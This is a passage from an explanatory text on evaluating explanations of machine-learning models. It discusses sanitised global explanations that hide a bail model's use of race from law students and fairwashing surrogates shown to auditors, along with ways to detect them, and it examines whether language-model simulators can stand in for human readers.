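The most informative addition would be results at several values of k. If the bank's model had 60 features, different groups of risk managers could see the top 3, the top 10, the top 30 or all 60, and answer the same questions. The bank would have some reason to use the top 10 in later studies if the groups with 10, 30 and 60 features did about equally well on both ordinary and unusual applicants, but not if scores were still changing between 30 and 60. Because risk managers are scarce, the bank might first measure how scores change with k in a larger group of lay people, using a task that requires no knowledge of lending.

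## Can a global explanation persuade experts and still mislead them?

A top-k display omits features to save space, but a developer can also omit features because readers would object to them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tried this on law students, using a model that decides which defendants are too risky to release on bail. Hardly any of the students who saw the model's actual rules were willing to use it. Most were willing if they saw a global explanation edited to leave out the features they would object to. That explanation matched the model's output for 98% of defendants.

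### A bail model that uses race

The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail. Each record had 37 features and a label, which was "risky" if the defendant had fled or committed a new crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often voted to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

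They then built a model that did the opposite on both counts. Its rules divide defendants by race, and one of the rules for African Americans labels men who don't pay rent as risky. The model ignores earlier jail terms and missed court dates. It was right on 83% of test cases.

The model was a readable rule set, but the program that explained it used only its outputs, as it would have to with a neural network. The program was based on MUSE, a method that searches for a short rule set with high fidelity, and was modified so that it could ban chosen features from the rules and give extra credit for including others. It produced three global explanations, called bare, mixed and sanitised here. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment, and each saw either one of these explanations or the model's own rules.

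| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Mixed explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Bare explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Sanitised explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The three fidelity scores are too close to account for the differences in trust, and the students' written reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but people apparently still concluded that a model did not use race if its explanation left out race.

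The last column measures trust in the model, not how persuasive the explanation is. Ranking the three explanations by trust would put the mixed one last, even though it led readers to the same verdict as the real rules did and may have been as persuasive as the sanitised one.

### How a false explanation can match every output

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't rule this out. Their example has two features, x₁, which users want the model to use, and x₂, which they want it to ignore. In the data the two are perfectly correlated, so x₁ = x₂ in every case. The model and its explanation are:

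model: output 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: output 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Because x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, the two rules always give the same output. The explanation therefore has 100% fidelity, even though it uses the wrong feature.

Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version for imperfect correlation. Let L(F, G) be the share of cases in which F and G give different outputs. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it includes the features users want and leaves out the ones they object to. B is the actual model, and E is its best readable explanation without any restriction on features. B₊ is the best acceptable imitation of B, which may be as complicated as necessary, and E₊ is the best explanation of B₊ that is both readable and acceptable. Then:

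L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here ε_R is L(B₊, B), the error from imitating the model without the objectionable features, and ε_A is the extra error from restricting the features in the explanation of B₊. The proof uses the fact that if two programs disagree about a case, any third program disagrees with at least one of them. Replacing B with B₊ therefore adds at most ε_R to the error, restricting the explanation adds at most ε_A, and returning to B adds at most another ε_R.

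Suppose the best unrestricted explanation is wrong about the model in 1% of cases, ε_R is 0.5% and ε_A is 0.2%. Then some acceptable explanation is wrong in at most 2.2% of cases, so its fidelity is at least 97.8%. The important condition is a small ε_R, which requires the other features to contain enough information to replace the missing ones, as postcodes often do for race.

An explanation with high fidelity can also omit a prohibited feature that affects only a few people. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) uses a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. If Black men were 3% of the candidates, the explanation "everyone passes" would have 97% fidelity, even without any correlated features.

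A company could exploit either weakness. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a surrogate that is fairer than the real model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports how well such surrogates can imitate models trained on four datasets. The surrogates were less than half as unfair as the models they imitated. Their fidelity was still above 92% for predicting incomes, 96% for marketing, 90% for credit defaults and 81% for reoffending, so an auditor who accepted anything above 90% would have passed the first three.

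### Fidelity when features come apart

The proof depends on testing fidelity with data in which the two features are correlated. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) point out that fidelity drops sharply once the same two features vary independently. If each is then positive half the time, the explanation agrees with the model in only half of the cases, no better than chance.

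They also tested how a change in the data affects real explanations. They used MUSE to explain a neural network with bail data from one state, then tested the rules on defendants from another. Fidelity fell from 0.75 to 0.59. Their own method searches for rules that stay accurate under the worst of a range of small changes to the inputs. With this method, a single rule set started lower, at 0.64, but fell only to 0.61. Separate rule sets for several subgroups had higher fidelity in both states, at 0.82 and 0.77, though people have more to read.

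Moving to a new state changes many things at once, so it isn't a precise test for a hidden use of race. For the bail model, a researcher could change only the race in each defendant's record and run the model again. The sanitised explanation doesn't use race, so its prediction would stay the same. Any change in the model's prediction would show that the model uses race in a way the explanation hides. The test requires access to the model and a suspicion about which feature to change. It can also create records unlike any in the data, and the model's behaviour on those may matter little in practice.

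Breaking correlations doesn't suit every purpose, however. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then applied two versions of SHAP to these features and to body mass index (BMI), which the model had never used. The version that breaks correlations gave BMI no credit, but the version that keeps them gave it some because BMI is correlated with other features, such as waist size. Giving BMI credit misdescribes the model's formula, but Chen and colleagues note that the same behaviour can expose a model that relies on proxies for a feature its developers removed.

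Readers may need that help, because an explanation that lists exactly the right features can mislead them too. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested local explanations on 350 crowdworkers who judged loan applications. Some saw a model that used the applicant's gender, and others saw one that used the applicant's university and counted attending a women's college against people. Both models approved women only about two thirds as often as men. The explanations came from the models' own weights, but they helped people notice the unfairness only when the word "gender" appeared. With both models, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than participants who didn't.

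Telling people about the bias and about which universities were mostly female made those who saw the university model more likely to call it unfair. When they also had explanations, they approved more women. A bank testing a global explanation could provide similar information by listing, beside each rule, the protected characteristics that correlate with the rule's features.

### What about forty law students can show

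Lakkaraju and Bastani report percentages but not group sizes. The percentages are consistent with 1 of 11 people for the model's own rules, 1 of 10 for the mixed explanation, 7 of 10 for the bare one and 8 of 9 for the sanitised one. Those groups total 40 people, but 41 took part. With groups this small, the exact percentages mean little.

The main result, that hiding what people dislike increased trust, still holds. The sanitised explanation was trusted by 8 of 9 people and the real rules by 1 of 11. If people were equally likely to trust either one, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest that adding information people like, namely jail terms and missed court dates, raised trust from 70% to 88%. There is almost no evidence for this, since chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, so adding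 the information may have had no effect.

The participants were students standing in for judges. Sixteen of the 47 said they knew the bail process in depth, and the rest claimed some familiarity. A judge who has seen how closely housing and arrests correlate with race in one county might ask what the rules had left out, or might be too busy to ask. All the students had also recently answered a survey about which features a bail model should leave out. This probably made them quicker to reject rules that mentioned race, and perhaps less wary of rules that didn't.

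Each student answered one yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, based on the explanation. A "no" could mean that the student understood the rules and disliked them, didn't believe the explanation, or wanted more information before deciding. The students' written reasons help distinguish these possibilities.

The students who said yes answered reasonably, because the sanitised rules they saw describe a model that considers relevant facts and leaves out race and gender. Neither more legal knowledge nor more careful reading would have revealed the missing features. The doctors in the pneumonia project could at least see the asthma rule before judging it.

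### Letting users question the model

One reply is that people should be able to explore the model instead of receiving one finished explanation. With MUSE, for example, a judge can ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get rules sorted by race. Lakkaraju and Bastani had the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment explore the model this way. After exploring several explanations, one of them trusted the model.

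That result is promising, and close to the 9.1% among students who saw the real rules. But with only six people, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. These six had also taken the survey on unwanted features, so they had a good idea of what to ask about. A risk manager who doesn't suspect that a loan model relies on the applicant's first language may never ask about it. Exploring might also make people warier of every model, including good ones, and the experiment didn't include a good model to test this.

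Later evidence from lending is less encouraging. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could also explore the AI through a dashboard or a chatbot. Both offered mostly local explanations, plus a global chart of how any chosen feature affects the output. The table shows how often people kept a correct first answer when the AI disagreed.

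| Help with the AI's advice | Kept a correct first answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot powered by a language model | 11% | 62 minutes |

People who could question the system were much more likely to give up a right answer because of its advice, and they were no more accurate overall. He and colleagues suspect that exploring gave people an illusion of understanding. Their participants were deciding single cases, whereas the law students were deciding whether to use a model. It's possible that questioning a model helps people decide whether to use it but makes them worse at deciding single cases with it.

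### Persuading by content and persuading by style

The sanitised explanation is an extreme case of a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense, but Herman assumes that the loss of fidelity is noticeable. In the bail experiment it barely was, since the sanitised explanation had a fidelity of 98.2% and the mixed one, which could use any feature, had 98.9%. A developer could therefore raise trust by nearly 80 points while losing 0.7 points of fidelity.

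Herman proposes two ways to keep persuasion under control. One is to work in two steps, first generating the most faithful explanation the format allows and then adapting it for readers. Researchers could test the first step by computer and keep human studies for the second. The other is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that the program optimises, with a term such as:

C Σᵢ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

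Here uᵢ is the output the user expects for case i, eᵢ is the output the explanation gives, and C is Herman's number for how much the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The term makes the concession to users' expectations explicit, but using it requires finding out what those expectations are, and Herman admits that any expectation missing from the formula will still distort the result.

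For the bail model, working in two steps would be more useful than comparing fidelity scores. An auditor comparing the mixed and sanitised explanations would immediately see that the sanitised one leaves out race and gender. This works only if the developer keeps the mixed explanation and hands it over.

Herman's sense of persuasion concerns the content of an explanation. Marusich and colleagues instead varied the style in their experiment on predicting grades and incomes. A language model wrote local explanations in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't change meaningfully with the style (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to fall as the writing became more persuasive. Stronger rhetoric didn't make people follow the AI more, either. Agreement with the AI rose with the neutral version, but the rise tapered off with the extreme one,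 perhaps because people found it unconvincing. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme version.

These results don't contradict the bail experiment. Every explanation in Marusich and colleagues' study made an honest case for the prediction the AI had actually made, and participants could see the person's details and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The law students in the bail experiment saw only the rules and never learned whether they had been right. Forceful wording apparently adds little when people can check the facts, but these results don't show how people respond to an explanation that leaves out the facts they would have checked.

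Adding facts can mislead as well. Correll and colleagues showed 83 crowdworkers the predictions of the model that fails Black men. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction. A second also saw accuracy figures for the whole model, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it was relevant to whether the model was fair. The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two. The first group was the most likely to notice a problem with race or gender, though only 12 of its 28 members did. The model's reported accuracy of 93.7% was lower than the 94.8% that anyone could get by predicting that every candidate would pass.

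### What a trust score needs beside it

88% trust could result from an excellent explanation of a good model or a misleading explanation of a bad one. To tell these apart, a study needs at least one flawed model that users ought to reject. It also needs a sound model, because otherwise an explanation that makes people reject every model would look like a success.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, follow this principle with local explanations. They showed people a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them deliberately wrong, and calculated:

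false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

People who read an argument for the answer accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone (75% compared with 61%), but they also accepted slightly more wrong ones (about 57% compared with about 54%). If accepting a wrong answer does serious harm, that increase may outweigh the benefit. False trust was still lower with the argument (44%) than without it (47%), so a reader given only that ratio would miss the increase. The ratio also depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include, so it is more useful to report the two acceptance rates separately.

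Suppose the bank tests two layouts of its loan rules on risk managers, each with a sound model and a flawed one.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who accept the sound model | 90% | 75% |
| Managers who accept the flawed model | 80% | 25% |
| Average trust | 85% | 50% |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 75% |

Layout A wins easily on trust, but its readers do little better than if they had guessed. The bank should use layout B.

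When managers accept the flawed model, the bank also has to find out why, which it can do by showing another group the model's real rules, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did. If that group rejects the model, the explanation hid the flaw. If that group accepts it too, either the managers don't recognise the flaw or they don't consider it serious, and a better explanation won't help. A bank that uses a neural network has no readable rules to show, so it would have to run this part of the study with a readable model instead. The result may not fully apply to the network, because a surrogate can probably imitate a short rule set more closely than it can imitate a network.

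Besides the usual average, the bank should report fidelity separately for groups of applicants who might suffer discrimination, and again after changing one feature at a time. Changing features can reveal that a surrogate leaves out one the model uses, even when the results by group show no problem. This test would have caught the sanitised bail rules only if someone had thought to change the defendant's race, so people who know the law and the applicants should choose which features to change, without relying on the explanation being tested.

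## Can a language model or other program stand in for the human reader?

The bank could also have a program read the rules. A risk manager needs more than three hours to read 400 rules, while a language model can process them in seconds and repeat the test for every layout. More efficient sampling of human ratings, as in the studies of neuron labels, still requires people to do some rating, but this method requires no human readers. Researchers call it automated simulatability, because a program (the simulator) replaces the person who predicts a model's outputs from its explanation.

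### Accuracy with and without the explanation

The simulator predicts the model's outputs for a set of inputs, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's score is the difference in accuracy:

Δ = A₁ − A₀

A₀ is the share of the simulator's predictions that match the model's output when the simulator doesn't have the explanation, and A₁ is the share that match when it does. If a simulator correctly predicts the bank model's decision for 700 of 1,000 applicants without the rules and for 820 with them, Δ is 12 percentage points. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's decision, even when that decision was a mistake. A negative Δ means the explanation misled the simulator.

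### Training a program for one task

Before researchers used language models to stand in for human readers, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate program, which they call an agent, for each combination of task and explanation. They trained the agent on examples with known answers, much as participants learn in a practice round, and then tested it on new ones.

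Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. Two used local explanations: predicting a model's output, and predicting whether the output would rise if one feature increased. The third used global explanations to detect whether a model's training data contained the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted, in which age 38 was carelessly entered for many high earners. For the first task, Chen and colleagues compared the agent with people in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 20 crowdworkers for each explanation, who answered 15 practice and 15 test questions. The table gives the agent's accuracy when it received the most data. GAM is a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

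| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Predict the output | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| Predict the output | None | 89% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| Predict the effect of a change | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Predict the effect of a change | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 60% | 49% |
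| Detect the fault | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Detect the fault | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| Detect the fault | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Detect the fault | None | 67% | 41% |

When the agent did much better with one explanation, people did better with it too. Small differences did not carry over to people. On the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation, while people's scores were in the opposite order. None of those differences in people's scores was significant, so the safest reading is that the agent can identify a clearly better explanation but little else.

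In the fault-detection task, the agent also helped determine how many explanations to show people. It detected the fault 63% of the time with SHAP explanations for one person, 84% with ten people and 99.8% with a hundred. A handful of local explanations evidently contained too little information to reveal a fault in the whole model reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their participants charts that combined the explanations for 1,000 people. Finding the right number by experimenting on people would have taken several more studies.

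Global tasks are laborious to set up, however. A model either has the fault or doesn't, so each model provides only one answer to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore had to train many models on different samples of the same data. The bank would have to do the same with loan models, and its agent would learn to detect only the faults the bank had thought to plant.

Chen and colleagues intend the agent to inform human studies, not replace them, because it leaves out much of what makes an explanation hard to use. In their pilot studies, people struggled when the second task had three or more features, so the final version had only two, the height and length of a piece of furniture. When the instructions defined the importance scores more fully, many participants wrongly took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. The agent received no instructions, so it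 could not make this mistake. It also has no trouble with a cluttered screen, and extra detail may even help it if the detail is informative.

This limit is serious for global explanations. The agent measures whether the information is present, and five layouts of the same 400 rules all contain the same information, so a good enough agent would score the same with each. Chen and colleagues set aside studies like the one with alien recipes for a similar reason. The rules in those studies already contain every answer, so the studies can only test how well people extract it.

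### Language models and people on the same questions

A language model needs no special training for the task and can work from an explanation in plain English. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) compared language models with people directly. A model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer. The simulator, which Hong and Roth call a judge, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version of the question. The explanations were local, since each covered one answer.

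On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. When 28 student volunteers took the same test with explanations by GPT-4, their accuracy rose by only 2 points, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700 and may well be due to chance, but the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The judge's yes-or-no answers matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

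Part of the gap between judges and people comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, the weaker judge answered 57% of the questions without an explanation and 91% with one, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 84% and 88%, respectively. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it declined less often. If it had guessed at random on the questions it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points, or half as much. On the same kind of altered question, people's accuracy went from 46% to 47%.

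The size of Δ also depends on the simulator. The stronger simulator gained less because it could already predict more of the answers without the explanations. A bank that used only the weaker one would conclude that the explanations were twice as useful.

### Explanations that supply missing facts

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used a similar test to compare attributions put into words with explanations that models write about themselves. Three models answered 1,204 questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. All the explanations were local, and no people took the test. The table shows the range of gains across the three models, where a prediction counts as right only if it exactly matches the model's answer.

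| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most important sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most important word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

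These gains are hard to interpret because the judge never saw the passage. An explanation that quotes or describes the passage gives the judge facts it lacks, whether or not it reveals how the model works. In one example, the judge could learn from the explanation that the passage doesn't contain anything about an Office of Eastern Medicine. When the question was when that office was founded, the judge made up a date without the explanation, but correctly predicted with it that the model would give no answer.

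Hong and Roth ran two controls that help to separate the effects. For one of the models, they replaced the most important sentence with a random one, and the gain fell from 16.9 points to 4.5, so the choice of sentence mattered. They also gave the judge a different model's step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over all combinations, the gain was 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, so about nine tenths of the benefit didn't require an explanation of the right model. This control is strict, since models that read the same passage may reason alike, but the large gain for step-by-step reasoning clearly doesn't measure insight into one particular model.

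Changing the simulator also changed the results. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from the most important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, though step-by-step reasoning still ranked first.

These explanations also differ in length, which is a problem for any comparison of top-k displays. Including the introduction, the most important sentence took about 36 words and the most important word took ten. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), by Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, so a top-1 display may contain one word, two words or many more. The fidelity test therefore gives each kind of explanation the same number of words. The paper also tests how much each kind helps an agent model reproduce another model's decisions, and pairs of phrases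 helped most. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints these results. The explanations were again local. People had annotated the texts for a separate measure of plausibility, but nobody checked whether the explanations that helped the agent would also help a person.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A simulator may also know the task so well that it doesn't need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), using both global and local explanations. The models being explained sorted texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. The global explanations listed the concepts that counted most for or against each class, each shown as a few typical words. Four language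 models acted as simulators, and no people took part. Each simulator made 10,000 predictions with each main type of prompt. A person taking 30 seconds per prediction would need about 83 hours to make 10,000.

The lists of concepts generally raised accuracy by only one to three points for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every type of explanation than without one.

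On the film reviews, the simulators were classifying the reviews instead of predicting what the model would do. Poché and colleagues had picked the reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the model only 50% of the time. The simulators' predictions matched the model on 45% to 53% of the reviews, but they matched the correct answer on more than 90%, even with no explanation or examples.

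On several other datasets, simulators given only the class names scored above 70%. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). They presumably matched this many because many language models misclassify the same texts. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a simulator learned anything about the model from its explanation.

The quality of the explanation made little difference either. For the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another listed only academic words, such as "professor" and "faculty", as evidence against. Both methods scored 71.2% on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the simulators explicitly to reproduce the model's output, even where their own answers would differ, generally lowered their scores.

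Disguising the classes as "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on is meant to stop the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but it can reward explanations that merely reveal the class names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation that only named the real class behind each label. It raised accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanation and beat the best genuine method by 2.2 points. With the real class names visible, the same dummy made no significant difference. In the bank's case, if "approve" and "refuse" were disguised as A and B, an explanation could score well by revealing that A means "approve", because the simulator could then use its general knowledge of lending.

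Despite these results, the simulators may still have used the explanations. Gains were clearest where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and general knowledge helped less. The simulators were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models may make better use of an explanation, but they also know more about most tasks, so they could also answer more easily without it.

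### Controls for the bank's rules

A researcher can detect most of these problems by replacing the explanation with something that ought not to work.

| Control | What the simulator receives | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The applications and the possible decisions | General knowledge is enough to predict the model |
| Empty explanation | Text of the same length that reveals nothing about the model | Any additional text changes the predictions |
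| Shuffled explanation | The real rules with their decisions reassigned at random | The simulator is not using the rules |
| Another model's explanation | Rules from a different loan model | The rules help by conveying facts about lending in general |
| Leaked labels | Only the meaning of the disguised decisions | The test rewards giving away the labels |

The usual Δ is the accuracy with the real explanation minus the accuracy with no explanation. Subtracting the accuracy with shuffled rules instead shows how much the content of the rules contributes.

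The choice of test cases matters just as much. Suppose the bank's model makes the decision that common sense suggests for 90% of applicants. A simulator that never uses the rules can then score 90%, and using them perfectly could add only 10 points. If the researcher picks applicants so that the model departs from common sense half the time, the possible gain is 50 points. The pneumonia model offers a natural test of this kind, because a simulator that relied on general medical knowledge would predict a high risk for patients with asthma, while one that used the rules would predict a low risk.

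An even more direct check is to reverse a single rule. If the simulator's predictions for the applicants that rule covers don't change, it isn't using the rule. Poché and colleagues also recommend running several simulators and reporting each one's results separately.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

With these controls, simulation eases the problem of length. The bank could use a simulator to compare displays of different lengths on thousands of applicants. This would show how much information a shorter display loses, but not how much people can take in. In the apartment experiments, people with the eight-feature formula predicted the model's estimates less accurately than people with no formula. A program would have predicted every estimate correctly, whether it applied that formula or the shorter one.

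We learn less about people from a simulator as it gets better at applying a surrogate's rules. If it applies them without error, it matches the model exactly as often as the rules do, so its accuracy is the fidelity of the rules. It would score almost the same with the sanitised bail rules, which hide the use of race, as with the mixed ones. To measure more than fidelity, a simulator would have to make errors where people do, and the comparison with student volunteers gives little sign of that.

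Simulation does not solve the problem of finding qualified judges either. A risk manager may refuse to use a model precisely because she can predict its decisions perfectly. The fault-detecting agent came closest to judging a whole model, but it had learned what to look for from labelled examples. The bank could ask a language model to judge the rules as a risk manager would, but it would then need verdicts from real risk managers to check whether the two agree.

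The gap between the proxy task and the real one also remains, and the simulator adds a second gap between program and person. Two moderately good substitutes can add up to a useless one. If r is the correlation between simulators' and people's scores on the proxy task, and s is the correlation between people's scores on the proxy and on the real task, the correlation between the simulators' scores and the real task can be as low as:

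rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r and s are both 0.7, this comes to −0.02, so the simulator could be useless for predicting results on the real task even though both values are fairly high. To check this, the bank would have to compare the simulator's ranking of layouts with its own risk managers' results on the real task.

A simulator's failures are more useful than its successes for screening displays. If a well-trained agent easily finds a planted fault in the full rules but not in a top-ten display, the display probably lacks the evidence, and the bank can discard it before booking any risk managers. This doesn't apply to faults that take knowledge the agent lacks, such as a fault in a rule about long employment that a former prisoner would notice.
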